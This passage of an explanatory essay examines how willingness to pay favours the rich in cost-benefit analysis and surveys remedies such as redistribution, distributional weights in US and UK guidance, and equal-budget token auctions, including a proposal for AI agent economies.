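Argenziano and Gilboa (2016), in *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market*, call the market's rule "one dollar, one vote". They contrast it with a "one person one vote" rule based on the nineteenth-century economist Edgeworth's suggestion to treat the smallest improvement a person can notice as equal for everyone. A starving person notices the benefit of ten cents' worth of bread, while someone who spends 500 dollars a day probably wouldn't notice the benefit of one more dollar. They argue that experimenters can measure such thresholds, at least in principle, so comparisons between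 people need not be the guesswork that Robbins thought they were.

Their example is a parking space beside a university building. Frank uses a wheelchair and his colleague Ted does not. Ted would hardly notice the three steps on the way from the other spaces, but they would be a real obstacle for Frank, so Edgeworth's rule gives Frank the space. If the university sold it to the highest bidder and Ted were much richer than Frank, Ted might get it.

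Edgeworth's rule also needs a defence, because it gives extra weight to people with unusually fine perception, and it isn't obvious that they should count for more. But a planner that rejects the rule must still choose how to weight people. Dividing the doses by price gives the two patients weights of 90 and 10, while dividing the doses equally gives the patients equal weight. If the planner's goal is well-being, deferring to prices means choosing the weights of 90 and 10.

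### Are the market's weights a mistake?

Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short note on Negishi's paper from an American think tank, concludes that the desires of people with the least need get the greatest weight. That is a fair reading of the medicine example, but it doesn't follow from the theorem alone. If we multiplied the poorer patient's utility by nine, their purchases wouldn't change, but their weight in the market would be nine times smaller. So the weights depend on how we scale each person's utility, and we can't meaningfully compare them until both patients are on a common scale. The example put them on one by assuming that the same doses do the same good to both, a comparison that someone who shares Robbins's doubts can reject while still accepting the theorem.

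Under Negishi's assumptions, every Pareto-efficient outcome, not just a market outcome, maximises some weighted sum of utilities. One example is an equal division of everything between people with the same tastes. The theorem identifies the weights that go with a market outcome, but it doesn't show that they are the right ones. Argenziano and Gilboa point out that Negishi wanted a mathematical tool and was not recommending these weights.

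Trade did not create the inequality in the example either. Argenziano and Gilboa imagine an economy where money is the only good, so nobody can trade. However unequally the money is held, the outcome is efficient and maximises a sum weighted towards the rich. They argue that markets can be faulted for accepting inequality, but that the initial holdings cause it. Someone who thinks the richer patient earned the 90 units fairly and may spend them freely has a reason to accept the 90–10 split that doesn't depend on maximising well-being.

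That defence suits a market better than a planner. A planner instructed to make the city better off claims to be doing something like making people as well off as possible, while a seller of medicine makes no such claim about patients. The planner can't cite the fairness of past earnings without adding a principle that its instruction doesn't contain.

Some economists use the market's weights on purpose. According to Argenziano and Gilboa, equal weights in a climate policy model would imply that rich regions should make large immediate transfers to poor ones, whatever happens to the climate. Modellers who consider such transfers impractical or beside the point sometimes use Negishi's weights to take existing inequality as given. This is a defensible way to isolate one question, but the resulting climate advice also gives less weight to a poor region's losses.

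### A park for the rich district

So far the patients have paid for their own medicine, but governments often provide things that the recipients don't buy, and willingness to pay then has a different effect. In *Is Efficiency Biased?* (2018), the law professor Zachary Liscow begins with a city that can build neighbourhood parks for 1 million dollars each. The residents of a rich district would pay 2 million for a park and those of a poor district would pay 500,000, although a park is assumed to add the same amount to well-being in either place. A city that maximises surplus builds a park in the rich district, for a surplus of 1 million, whether or not its residents pay for it, and builds none in the poor district, where a park would lose 500,000.

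Critics had made this kind of point before. In an example from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, a poor man would sell a beloved book for 2 dollars, and a rich man who is only mildly interested would pay 3, so efficiency favours taking the book from the poor man and giving it to the rich man. To find out how far such examples generalise, Liscow sorted efficient policies into three classes, based on whether someone would receive more from the policy if they became richer and nothing else about them changed.

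A policy is *neutral* if rich and poor people would receive the same under it. Liscow imagines a factory whose smoke dirties the clothes at a laundromat. The factory could fit filters for 5,000 dollars; otherwise, the laundromat must spend 10,000 on an air purifier. The efficient rule makes the factory liable because the filters cost less, and the laundromat gets clean air. The laundromat owner's income makes no difference, because 10,000 dollars of lost profit is 10,000 dollars to anyone. Many rules about contracts, companies and finance work this way.

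If the smoke drifts over houses instead, the policy becomes *rich-biased*. A rich homeowner might pay 10,000 dollars for clean air, and a poor one in an identical house 2,500. Because the filters still cost 5,000, the efficient rule protects the rich homeowner and leaves the poor one to breathe the smoke without compensation, even if both dislike it equally.

*Poor-biased* policies give people less as they get richer. Liscow suggests bus services and perhaps public swimming pools as examples. Rich people who drive, for instance, may be willing to pay little for another bus. Such cases are rare because rich people spend more overall than poor people, so there can't be many broad categories of goods for which they would pay less.

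As people get richer, another dollar adds less to their well-being, and another unit of a good may also add less. Liscow shows that a good is rich-biased if the value of the dollar falls faster. Clean air may benefit a rich person as much as a poor person, but the rich person will pay more for it because each dollar matters less to them. Buses can be an exception because richer people are more likely to have cars, so the value of another bus can fall faster than the value of another dollar.

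"Neutral" here refers only to who gets the clean air. A loss of 10,000 dollars might still ruin one laundromat owner and barely inconvenience another, so a planner that cares about well-being has reason to look at neutral policies too.

Some American government practices are rich-biased. In 2016, Department of Transportation guidance valued an hour saved by passengers on planes and high-speed trains more than an hour saved by other travellers between cities, because the first group had higher incomes. Applicants for one federal grant programme had to use these values, which made an airport project easier to justify than a bus project that saved as much time. In other cases, agencies use a single average value for everyone. Liscow also lists evidence that poor neighbourhoods tend to have worse parks, more dangerous roads and longer waits to vote, but does not claim that efficiency analysis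 caused any of this.

To show how much well-being is at stake, Liscow compares two towns with equal populations. Richtown has an income of 9 per person and Poortown 1. Both start with equally dirty air, and a new technology provides ten units of clean air to divide between them. In the model, utility is logarithmic in both income and clean air. Liscow treats giving all ten units to Richtown as the efficient choice and compares it with an even split. People who didn't know which town they would live in would give up 45% of an average income to have the even split.

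Liscow's figure seems too high. Under Liscow's own utility function, Poortown would pay 0.50 for its first unit and Richtown only about 0.08 for its tenth, so giving everything to Richtown does not maximise willingness to pay. The split that does gives Richtown eight units and Poortown two. Compared with that split, the even split is worth about 13% of an average income. The bias is still large for a single decision about air quality, but much smaller than Liscow's figure.

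### How much does a bid reveal?

Another law professor, Oren Bar-Gill, has tried to measure how badly wealth distorts willingness to pay as a guide to well-being. Bar-Gill, in *Willingness to Pay* (2021), starts from studies of reported happiness, which suggest that well-being rises with roughly half the logarithm of wealth. If a policy would add Δu to the well-being of someone with wealth w, the most they would pay, m, satisfies

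½ ln w − ½ ln(w − m) = Δu,

because paying m must cost them exactly as much well-being as the policy adds. Solving for m gives

m = w(1 − e^(−2Δu)).

People therefore offer the same fraction of their wealth for the same gain in well-being, so someone with ten times the wealth offers ten times as much.

Bar-Gill then considers two policies, one that helps a richer person and one that helps a poorer person, and asks how much larger the poorer person's gain could be while the richer person still bids more. If bids were a perfect guide to gains, it couldn't be larger.

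The answer depends heavily on who pays. Suppose first that people other than the beneficiaries pay, as when general taxes fund better schools. Bar-Gill compares Americans at the 70th and 30th percentiles of wealth, who own about $280,000 and $19,000. The poorer person's gain in welfare can be about 14 times as large as the richer person's and still count for less in money if the policy is small, and 200 times as large for the largest policies in the calculation. For people at the 60th and 40th percentiles, the multiple ranges from 3.4 to nearly 17.

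The figures for small policies are close to the ratio between the two people's wealth, as the formula implies. The figure of 200 instead comes from Bar-Gill's assumption that nobody will pay an amount that leaves them below a subsistence level of about 13,500 dollars. Someone who owns 19,000 dollars can therefore bid at most 5,500 for anything, including their own life. Their bid stops rising at that limit, however much more they have to gain.

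These numbers are rough. They rest on the assumption that money affects everybody's well-being in the same way, and they are based on net wealth, which is much more unequal than income. People pay for many things out of income, so the real distortion may well be smaller. But if a dollar means less to the rich, it is hard to dispute that the distortion favours their preferences.

One remedy is to value a benefit at the whole population's average willingness to pay for it. Suppose one policy would save 1,000 rich people's lives and another would save 2,000 poor people's. The first might rank higher if lives are valued by what each person would pay, but the second ranks higher if every life is given the same average value. This works for benefits that nearly everyone wants about equally, such as a lower risk of death.

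When the people who benefit from a policy also pay for it, a planner learns more from individual bids than from their average. Suppose a new safety feature would raise the price of a car. A poorer driver would pay up to 100 dollars for it, and a driver with 14.7 times the wealth would pay up to 1,470. The average is 785. A regulator that used the average might require a 700-dollar version in cheap cars, and the poorer driver would have to pay seven times what the feature is worth to them. The same regulator might reject a 1,000-dollar version for expensive cars, even though their buyers would pay for it. By Bar-Gill's formula, a small policy can cost up to 7.85 times what the poorer person would pay. The article's text gives 6.85, but that is the excess over what they would pay. Individual bids avoid both mistakes because each driver has weighed the feature against everything else they could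 buy.

| Who pays | Each person's own willingness to pay | Population average |
|---|---|---|
| Other people | Favours the rich, often by a wide margin | Works for benefits that everyone wants about equally |
| The people who benefit | A good guide to whether they gain | Makes the poor overpay and denies the rich things they would buy |

Prices work best in the bottom left cell, but even there they can increase inequality, since rich people will get expensive protections that poor people do not. Bar-Gill therefore considers the choice between the two measures harder here than when other people pay, and adds that inequality can build up over time. If a planner follows individual bids and its policies make the rich richer, the next round of bids will be an even worse guide to well-being, and the case for using willingness to pay will gradually weaken.

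### Buying more safety than people want

In *Willingness To Pay vs. Welfare* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes the strongest case for letting poor people's low bids stand. He agrees that willingness to pay matters only because it is connected to welfare, and that it often measures welfare badly. But suppose some people would pay only $60 for a health plan, and would pay $120 if they were twice as rich. Sunstein argues that the government does them "no favors" by making them pay $120, because they have better uses for the money, such as rent or food. If their poverty is unjust, the remedy is to give them more money, whereas a compulsory purchase leaves them less for everything else.

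Sunstein develops the argument with an imaginary city called Paretoville, where everyone is equally wealthy. Its citizens are well informed, and officials have no good reason to make them pay more for something than they think it is worth. Sunstein thinks the argument still holds when wealth is unequal, as long as people pay for what they get. They often do, even when a regulation seems to charge someone else. When American states introduced compensation for injured workers, the wages of non-union workers fell by almost exactly the value of the new benefits. Water companies also pass the cost of cleaner water on to their customers.

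When other people pay, Sunstein reaches the opposite conclusion. If removing a risk from drinking water costs 50 dollars per person and the people at risk would pay only 20, the regulation is inefficient. But if they bear only a tenth of the cost, they pay 5 dollars for something worth 20 to them. The water companies' owners and employees pay the other 45, and if they are much richer than the people at risk, total well-being may rise. Sunstein thinks Californian rules on air pollution may have worked like this. Buyers of new cars paid between 1,000 and 2,000 dollars for cleaner equipment, and the air improved most in the poorest neighbourhoods. Sunstein admits these facts don't prove that the gains exceeded the losses.

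Heinzerling and Ackerman (2007), in *Wasting Away in Paretoville*, reply that Sunstein's city is a bad place to start because its citizens make private purchases that affect nobody else, whereas public policy mostly concerns things that people share or do to one another. If John wants to "buy" a war and Cindy wants none, no purchase can satisfy them both. Heinzerling and Ackerman also complain that Sunstein lets willingness to pay turn into ability to pay "without so much as a blink". Finally, they argue that asking how much victims would pay to stop a harm assumes that victims should pay.

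They also object to Sunstein's view that redistributing money is better than regulating. They argue that if physical health is a better measure of welfare than what people can buy, there is no general reason to prefer a cash transfer to cleaner air. Sunstein concludes that India should spend less than the United States on reducing risks because Indians would pay less to reduce them, but they think it more natural to conclude that the United States should send India more aid.

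Sunstein (2007), replying to Heinzerling and Ackerman in the same journal, agreed that the real world is very different from Paretoville. That doesn't undermine his argument about the health plan. They show that few public decisions resemble a private purchase, but they don't show that a poor family gains from having to buy a 120-dollar plan it values at 60. Sunstein seems right about that case unless the family has misjudged what the plan would do for it, though Heinzerling and Ackerman seem right that the case is a bad model for decisions about a road, a factory or a war.

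Sunstein has continued to defend the measure. In *Willingness To Pay* (2025), he calls it imperfect but apparently the best and most practical way to capture a policy's effects on welfare. In *Two Cheers for Willingness to Pay* (2026), he goes further, calling its use "a precious human achievement", but grants that bids can reflect poor information, or low expectations that people formed because they had few opportunities.

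Because of this dispute, the planner of the rail yard can't interpret a low bid until it knows who would pay. Suppose the council funds the park from general taxes. If the park makes the area more attractive, landlords may raise rents nearby. Tenants who value the park at 10 dollars a month and pay 40 more in rent are worse off, so the planner would be right to treat their low bid as a warning. If their rents are fixed, the planner can learn very little from the same bid about how much they would gain compared with the taxpayers. Prices don't settle which case applies, so the planner has to predict what will happen to rents. If rents are fixed, it also has to decide how to compare the tenants' gain with the taxpayers' loss.

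### Do gains and losses cancel out?

Robin Hanson replies to such worries that gains and losses tend to cancel out over many decisions. Liscow traces this argument to a 1941 article in which Hicks thought it very probable that almost everyone would be better off after a long enough time if a society made every change that passed the Kaldor–Hicks test.

Whether Hanson's reply is plausible depends on the type of policy. It is reasonable for disputes between factories and laundromats. Across many such disputes, efficient rules will favour rich owners in some cases and poor owners in others. No owner wins because of their wealth, so the losses may even out while total profits grow.

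Gains can even out and still be shared unequally. Someone who owns ten laundromats is a party to about ten times as many disputes as someone who owns one, and someone who owns no business gains only through lower prices or better jobs. Neutral policies can therefore make most people richer while most of the gains go to people who already own a lot. This would matter more if automation moved income from workers to owners.

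There is no reason to expect the effects of rich-biased policies to cancel out. Suppose Liscow's city has ten rich and ten poor districts, all equally populated, and considers a park for each. It builds parks only in the ten rich districts and taxes every district 500,000 dollars. Together, the rich districts pay 5 million dollars for parks worth 20 million to them, while the poor districts pay 5 million and get nothing. Each decision passes the same test, and more decisions like these would widen the gap.

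Liscow thinks rich-biased policies probably far outnumber poor-biased ones, but leaves open how many policies are neutral. Researchers can often find out whether willingness to pay for a particular kind of policy rises with income. One analysis for the US Environmental Protection Agency, for example, found that people with twice the income would pay about twice as much to reduce their risk of death. So a planner could check whether it has reason to expect cancellation before relying on it.

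In the parks example, total surplus is 10 million dollars. The rich districts could refund the poor districts' 5 million and still gain 10 million, but the Kaldor–Hicks test does not require them to.

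## Can redistribution or weighting correct for wealth?

A government could tax the rich districts to compensate the poor ones. It could also give a poor person's dollar more weight than a rich person's, or give everyone a special currency to bid with. Each remedy can make a planner's choices depend less on wealth, but each also requires somebody to decide how one person's gains compare with another's, or how much purchasing power each person should have.

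### Maximise surplus, then redistribute

According to the *second welfare theorem*, which supports the tax remedy, a government can reach any Pareto-efficient outcome by transferring wealth and then letting people trade, under conditions much like the ones Negishi assumed. In the earlier example, two patients split 100 doses of medicine 90 to 10 because one had 90 units of wealth and the other had 10. If the government moves 40 units of wealth to the poorer patient, both have 50. Each spends half of that on medicine, the price stays at 0.50, and each gets 50 doses. The government doesn't have to ration the medicine or control its price.

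The second welfare theorem assumes *lump-sum* transfers, which people can't change by behaving differently. Real taxes depend mostly on what people earn and spend, so people can reduce them by working less. The theorem also covers every efficient outcome, however unequal, so somebody still has to choose which one to aim for.

The legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell argued in 1994 that, although taxes discourage work, they are a better way to help poor people than measures such as building them parks or favouring them in court. Liscow calls this the "double distortion" argument. Suppose courts award poor accident victims more than the harm they suffered. People who might have to pay will then spend more on road safety than it is worth. Everyone also has a reason to earn less, because a lower income brings larger awards. An income tax that moved the same amount of money would also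 discourage earning, but it would not distort spending on safety.

The same reasoning applies to the poor district's park, which costs 1 million dollars and is worth 500,000 to the residents. If the city gave them 750,000 dollars in cash instead, they would be 250,000 better off than with the park, and taxpayers would save 250,000. This is a good argument against using parks to reduce poverty, provided that the residents would get the cash. According to Liscow, even Kaplow and Shavell accept some exceptions, and other scholars think there are many more.

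### Do the losers get their money?

Kaplow later suggested that politics may settle on some overall level of redistribution. If a policy then made the poor worse off, voters would support higher transfers until the old balance returned. Liscow assumes instead that a policy's effects "stick". Higher transfers could be hard to pass, because a bill in the US Congress has to get past at least nine points where opponents can block it. Few voters know how a particular policy changed the distribution of income, and the people who gained from it may be well organised.

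The evidence is thin, and Liscow doesn't claim to know which assumption is right. When state courts ordered more spending on schools, which mostly benefited the poor, legislatures did not cancel the gain through taxes or other spending, even decades later. When courts ordered more spending on prisons, states seem to have paid for it by cutting programmes for people on low incomes. The school case supports Liscow's assumption, but because it concerns a lasting gain to the poor, it doesn't show how often people who lose from an efficient policy go uncompensated.

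Compensation may also come late. Liscow argues that at a discount rate of 5% a year, a ten-year delay is closer to no compensation than to immediate compensation. This seems to be a slip. If the losers are compensated for a permanent loss only from the eleventh year onwards, they still recover about 61% of its present value.

The answer probably depends on who decides. Liscow expects distributional effects to persist more often when they come from courts and agencies, which can't easily adjust taxes, than when they come from legislatures. A planner that controls only the city's land is more like an agency. It can't assume somebody else will compensate the neighbours of the depot, so it has to predict whether anyone will.

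If the optimiser predicts that the losers will be paid, it can judge the whole package, including the payment, and doesn't need a test of hypothetical compensation. If it predicts that they won't be, the fact that the winners could have paid them is a weak defence. *Negishi welfare weights in integrated assessment models* (Stanton, 2010) quotes the economist Amartya Sen making this point, in a passage that calls compensation tests "either redundant or unconvincing".

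### Counting a poor person's dollar for more

If the transfers won't happen, the planner can allow for income when it adds up gains and losses. A *distributional weight* is a number by which it multiplies a person's gains and losses in money. The usual formula is

weight = (median income ÷ the group's income)^ε,

where ε is the *elasticity of the marginal utility of income*, or how quickly the value of another dollar falls as income rises. If ε is 1, doubling someone's income halves the value to them of another dollar. If ε is 2, it cuts the value to a quarter.

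Acland and Greenberg (2023), in *Distributional weighting and welfare/equity tradeoffs*, derive the formula from the utility function

u(y) = (y^(1−ε) − 1)/(1 − ε),

where y is income, with u(y) = ln y when ε is 1. One more dollar adds y^(−ε) to utility. Dividing this by what a dollar would add at the median income gives the weight. The division removes the arbitrary unit in which we measure utility, because multiplying everyone's utility by ten leaves the ratio unchanged. A weighted bid is therefore roughly what the same person would pay for the same benefit if they had the median income.

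Suppose incomes are half the median in the poor district and twice the median in the rich one. A park still costs 1 million dollars, and taxpayers with a weight of 1 pay for it. Weighting multiplies the poor district's bid of 500,000 dollars by 2^ε and divides the rich district's bid of 2 million dollars by the same factor.

| Elasticity | Poor district's park, weighted benefit (millions) | Rich district's park, weighted benefit (millions) | What the planner builds |
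|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 2.00 | Rich district's park only |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Both parks break even |
| 1.4 | 1.32 | 0.76 | Poor district's park only |
| 2 | 2.00 | 0.50 | Poor district's park only |

The residents' bids are the same in every row. An elasticity of 0 means counting every dollar equally, so a planner that uses no weights has also chosen a row.

Liscow stipulated that a park does the same good in either district. Given these incomes and bids, that is true only if the elasticity is 1. If it is 1.4, the same bids imply that the poor district's park does about 1.7 times as much good as the rich district's. A planner therefore can't set the bids, the elasticity and the benefits independently, because any two determine the third.

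The result also depends on who pays. Suppose the elasticity is 1.4 and the poor district has to fund its own park through a local tax. The cost now gets the same weight as the benefit, so the planner compares a weighted cost of 2.64 million dollars with a weighted benefit of 1.32 million and rejects the park. No elasticity could change that, because the weight multiplies both sides. Weights matter only when some people pay for what others get. Rejecting the park fits Sunstein's view that a government does not help poor people by making them buy something they value at less than its price.

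### Where does the elasticity come from?

Economists estimate the elasticity from choices about insurance and saving, in which people give up money when they are better off to have more when they are worse off. For example, suppose someone with 100,000 dollars has a one-in-ten chance of losing half of it, an expected loss of 5,000 dollars. By the utility function above, they would pay up to about 6,700 dollars for full insurance if their elasticity is 1, and about 9,100 if it is 2. Economists can therefore infer the elasticity from the most the person will pay, if the person understands the risk and the function describes them well.

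Acland and Greenberg combined 1,727 estimates from 158 studies and found an average elasticity of 1.61, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.18 to 2.04. They think this range is narrow enough to support a consensus. Across the range, weights vary little for people near the middle of the income distribution, but they vary more for poorer people. A household at the 25th percentile of American incomes would get a weight between 2.0 and 3.2, and one at the 10th percentile would get between 4.2 and 11.9, so the exact elasticity matters most for policies that affect the very poor.

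Acland and Greenberg argue that these *utility weights* are a technical matter, because they correct a bias in measuring well-being and rest on preferences that economists can observe. *Equity weights* give extra importance to the well-being of people who are already badly off, and Acland and Greenberg consider them a moral choice that analysts should leave to accountable decision makers.

They also think equity weights hide information. Suppose one policy gives the rich 100 units of well-being and takes 25 from the poor, while another takes 100 from the rich and gives the poor 75. If the poor's well-being counts double, both policies score 50, though the first raises total well-being by 75 and the second lowers it by 25. Acland and Greenberg would instead report the *break-even weight*, the weight on the poor at which a policy's overall score changes sign. It is 4 for the first policy and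 about 1.33 for the second. A mayor who would count the poor's well-being double can then approve both policies while still seeing that their effects are very different.

The distinction is useful, but utility weights are less purely technical than Acland and Greenberg suggest. The insurance example shows how much more one person values a dollar when poor than when rich, but it can't show that two people with the same income benefit equally from a dollar. Acland and Greenberg illustrate this with two people who have the same income and would pay the same for a fishing trip, though one is easier to please and enjoys it more. They reply that a planner compares groups, not individuals, so it needs to assume only that such differences are spread evenly across the groups.

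This assumption is much weaker than assuming everybody is alike, and it seems reasonable for most groups. It is doubtful for some, such as the residents of a district with a much higher rate of disability, who may get more from an extra dollar than other people with the same income. Acland and Greenberg also admit that nobody could test the assumption without already having a way to compare people's well-being. Robbins's objection to such comparisons therefore still applies to a method based on observed choices.

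Acland and Greenberg also accept that weights would be a mistake if the planner only wanted to know whether the winners could compensate the losers, because that depends on actual dollars rather than weighted ones. The decision to use weights therefore depends on first deciding to pursue well-being.

### The American experiment

The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal regulation, adopted weights in 2023 when it revised Circular A-4, its guidance on how agencies should analyse the costs and benefits of new rules. The revised circular allowed agencies to use the formula above with an elasticity of 1.4. OMB issued a draft in April and the final version in November, and the Trump administration rescinded the revision in January 2025 (Robinson 2025, *Guidance Is Not Enough*).

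Many specialists opposed the weights, including the past presidents of the Society for Benefit-Cost Analysis, who wrote a joint letter to OMB. Critics objected to how steeply the weights fall as income rises. If the median income is 75,000 dollars, a household with 25,000 gets a weight of 4.7 and a household with 400,000 gets about 0.1. A flood barrier that protects only the poorer household's 25,000-dollar house would then be worth building at a cost of up to 116,000 dollars. The owner would be better off with 70,000 dollars in cash instead, and taxpayers would save 46,000.

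This is Kaplow and Shavell's argument again, and it has the same limitation. Cash is better than the barrier if somebody will pay it. If nobody will, the planner has to choose between the barrier and nothing, and a planner without weights would refuse to spend more than 25,000 dollars on the barrier. The example is still a good reason to consider cash first.

Critics also complained that nobody outside the agency could reproduce its choice of 1.4, and that the weights reflected one administration's idea of social welfare rather than the country's. Both complaints seem fair, but the analysis still relies on a view of social welfare now that the weights are gone. If agencies treat net benefits as a measure of how much better off people are, they are now using an elasticity of 0, far outside the range that Acland and Greenberg found.

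Acland helped write the first weighted analysis to appear in the *Federal Register*, the US government's official journal, while working at the Food and Drug Administration in 2024. In *Distributional weighting in benefit–cost analysis is practical and effective*, a report for Equitable Growth, Acland (2025) defends the method and proposes improvements. Very high weights could let the effects on a few poor people outweigh everyone else's, so Acland would keep all weights between 0.2 and 5. Acland estimates that about 85% of American households would have weights within these limits anyway. Acland calls the limits "an arbitrary choice" and says researchers know little about what a dollar is worth to people outside that range.

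Some other improvements correct less obvious errors. Agencies often know only how many people fall into each income bracket, so they apply the weight for the middle of the bracket to everyone in it, which can be too low. Suppose the median income is 80,000 dollars, the elasticity is 1, and a bracket contains one household with 20,000 and one with 60,000. Their weights are 4 and 1.33, which average 2.67, but the weight at the middle of the bracket is 2. Using income before taxes and benefits makes poor households look poorer than they are, which gives them too much weight. Acland recommends using data on individual households where possible, which avoids both problems.

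### Weights in Britain

HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the British government's guide to appraising projects, still allows weights. It uses the same formula with an elasticity of 1.3, after adjusting incomes for household size. Analysts may apply the weights to policies with large distributional effects, but must then show the unweighted results as well. For the poor district's park, they would report a benefit of 1.23 million with weights and 0.5 million without. The guide warns against relying on any single measure of social value, so the final decision requires judgement.

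The Treasury has used different elasticities for different purposes. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance* assumes an elasticity of 1.0 when comparing people today with people in the future, who will probably be richer, though it also cites estimates of 1.3 and 1.5. With the same assumptions about the parks and their residents, both parks break even at 1.0, but only the poor district's park is worth building at 1.3.

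Even with an agreed elasticity, a planner has to know who ends up with the benefit. *Distribution Incidence Research* (2026), a consultants' report for the Department for Transport, found the case for weights persuasive but saw serious obstacles to using them in transport. Few traffic models separate travellers by income, and the available income data are too coarse for most local projects. The benefits of a new road or railway also pass from travellers to other people through prices, wages and rents. The consultants tried to estimate how much passes on but could not produce usable figures.

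This problem can reverse a decision. Suppose a new bus route is worth 1 million pounds a year to tenants with half the median income. At an elasticity of 1.3, the weighted benefit is 2.46 million. If rents then rise by 800,000 pounds and the landlords have twice the median income, the tenants keep 200,000, which is weighted to 490,000, and the landlords' 800,000 is weighted to 320,000. The total is about 810,000, which is less than the unweighted benefit. A planner that applied the tenants' weight to the whole benefit would overstate it threefold.

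As a shortcut, the Department for Transport had proposed assigning weights by type of journey, such as a short bus trip to work, instead of by the traveller's income. The consultants preferred to wait for models that include income. They pointed out that the shortcut can't show how much of a project's benefit goes to richer or poorer travellers, which is the reason for using weights.

### Weights that keep the world unequal

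Economists who model climate change have used weights for the opposite purpose. Many of their models maximise the total utility of several world regions to calculate how much to cut emissions, and Negishi's weights keep large transfers to poor regions out of the solution.

According to Stanton, modellers first ran the model with no weights and no trade between regions, and calculated how much an extra dollar would add to utility in each region and period. They then set the weights so that an extra dollar counted the same in every region, and ran the model again.

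The modellers were open about their reasons in technical papers. One group wrote that without the weights, climate change would be "drowned by the vastly larger problem of underdevelopment". Another described the weights as each region's "dollar voting rights". Stanton complains that most of the officials and campaigners who used the results did not know about the weights, and took the recommended policy to be the best one for human welfare. It was the best one only if no redistribution between regions was possible.

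Stanton also finds the models inconsistent. They count a dollar of climate damage in 2100 for less than a dollar spent on cutting emissions now, on the principle that an extra dollar matters less to richer people and the assumption that people in the future will be richer. This weakens the case for costly action today. But when the models compare a farmer in a poor region with an office worker in a rich one in the same year, the weights cancel that principle, which would have favoured the farmer.

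The modellers could have kept transfers out of their advice in other ways. Stanton suggests publishing results with and without the weights, so that readers can see what difference they make. A modeller could also add a constraint that rules out transfers and still count a poor region's losses in full. Predicting that rich countries won't give money away doesn't require the welfare judgement that a flood in Bangladesh should be valued by its cost in dollars.

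### Bidding with equal budgets

Taxes and weights both leave people bidding with unequal amounts of money. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin instead imagined shipwrecked people on an uninhabited island who each receive the same number of clamshells and use them to bid for everything on the island. The auctioneer adjusts the prices until everything sells. The outcome passes Dworkin's *envy test*, meaning that nobody prefers someone else's purchases to their own. With equal budgets, anyone who preferred another person's purchases could have bought them at the same prices.

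To see how this keeps the useful part of prices, suppose the two patients now have different needs. One would spend 80% of any budget on medicine, and the other 20%. If the patient with the greater need has 10 units of wealth and the other has 90, they spend 8 and 18 units on the 100 doses. The price is 0.26 units per dose, so the patient with the greater need gets about 31 doses and the other gets about 69.

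Now suppose a planner gives each of them 50 tokens to spend on medicine or other things. They spend 40 and 10 tokens on medicine, the price is 0.50 tokens per dose, and they get 80 and 20 doses. The planner decided that they should have equal budgets and got the rest of the information from their bids, so it didn't have to examine either patient or decide how many doses each should have.

This works only if the tokens can also buy other things worth having. If they could buy only medicine, both patients would spend all 50 and get 50 doses each, and their bids would not show who needed the medicine more. Bids are informative when spending more on one thing leaves a person less to spend on others.

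Food banks in the United States have used a system like this since 2005. Feeding America, a national network of more than 200 food banks, used to offer each truckload of donated food to whichever food bank was next in the queue. The economist Canice Prendergast helped design the system that replaced the queue, in which food banks bid for loads with a currency called shares. They receive shares according to the need in their area, so budgets are not equal. They can save or borrow shares, which helps small food banks that bid only occasionally. A load that nobody wants can have a negative price, so a food bank earns shares by taking it.

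Prendergast found that the food banks chose very different food from what they had received under the queue. A food bank with plenty of local vegetables could save its shares for cereal, and another could buy a lot of cheap produce. Head office no longer had to know what was in every warehouse, the kind of local knowledge Hayek thought a central planner would lack. But the network still had to decide how to measure need, which no food auction could have determined.

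Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, propose a similar system for AI agents that act on behalf of people. Each user would receive the same amount of a virtual currency, and their agents would use it to bid for shared resources such as computing power, access to data, or priority in a queue. In one example, two assistants want to book the same holiday accommodation. The assistant whose user cares less gives way and receives some of the currency, which it can spend later on something that matters more to its user.

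This is a proposal, not an experiment, and Tomašev and colleagues discuss several weaknesses. Equal budgets don't make the agents equally good at bidding, and the paper cites early evidence that more capable assistants negotiate better deals. People who have no agent, or don't want one, would need another way to have their preferences counted. An agent would also have to understand its user well enough to bid reasonably.

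The effect of equal budgets also depends on whether users can exchange the currency for ordinary money, which Tomašev and colleagues suggest might be allowed under supervision. If users could exchange it freely, a rich user could buy as many tokens as they liked, and equal budgets would amount to a small equal gift of cash on top of very unequal wealth. If they couldn't, some poor users would be unable to sell tokens that they value less than the money, so a designer who wants the auction to stay independent of wealth has to accept preventing some trades that both sides want.

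Equal budgets may also be unfair to people whose needs are expensive. Frank, who uses a wheelchair, might have to spend most of his tokens on an accessible parking space, while Ted spends the same number on concerts. Frank could have bought Ted's concert tickets, so the auction passes the envy test, but he has less left for everything else. Dworkin tried to deal with this by asking how much insurance people would have bought against disability if they had all faced the same risk. Feeding America gives larger budgets where there is more need, which is simpler but requires an official measure of need.

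Budgets also give someone who cares a great deal about everything in the auction the same total influence as someone who barely cares about any of it. That is a drawback if the planner's goal is to maximise well-being, but it is the purpose of the system if the goal is to give people an equal say.

A council could use such an auction to divide evening hours on sports pitches, or places on next year's street repair list, without deciding for itself who wants what most. It would first have to decide whether every resident gets the same number of tokens, whether schoolchildren get any, and who may spend them on a child's behalf. To include the noise from the depot, it would also have to decide whether the neighbours must spend tokens to get quiet or the company must spend them to make noise.

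## Who must hold which rights before harms can be priced?

Before anyone can price the depot's noise, the law has to settle whether the neighbours must pay for quiet or the company must pay to make noise. The legal right that settles this is called an *entitlement*. In some cases it decides whether there is any noise at all. Economists sometimes treat it as a detail because, in simple cases, people who can bargain freely end up with the same amount of noise whoever holds the entitlement.

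### Pigou's tax and Coase's bargain

Suppose the depot charges 5 dollars for a night delivery, which exactly covers its costs, and customers order 1,000 a week. Each delivery also costs the neighbours 2 dollars' worth of sleep, so its full cost is 7 dollars. If the price were 7 dollars, customers would order only 800, so the other 200 deliveries are worth less to customers than their full cost. If those 200 are worth 6 dollars each on average, they waste about 200 dollars a week. A planner that took the 5-dollar price as the full cost of a delivery would approve all 1,000.

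Pigou's remedy was a tax equal to the harm. A 2-dollar tax raises the price to 7 dollars, customers drop the 200 deliveries, and the planner can rely on the price again. But, as Korinek pointed out, somebody first has to decide how much the harm counts. If they get it wrong, the new price is wrong too, and nothing in the market for deliveries will reveal the mistake.

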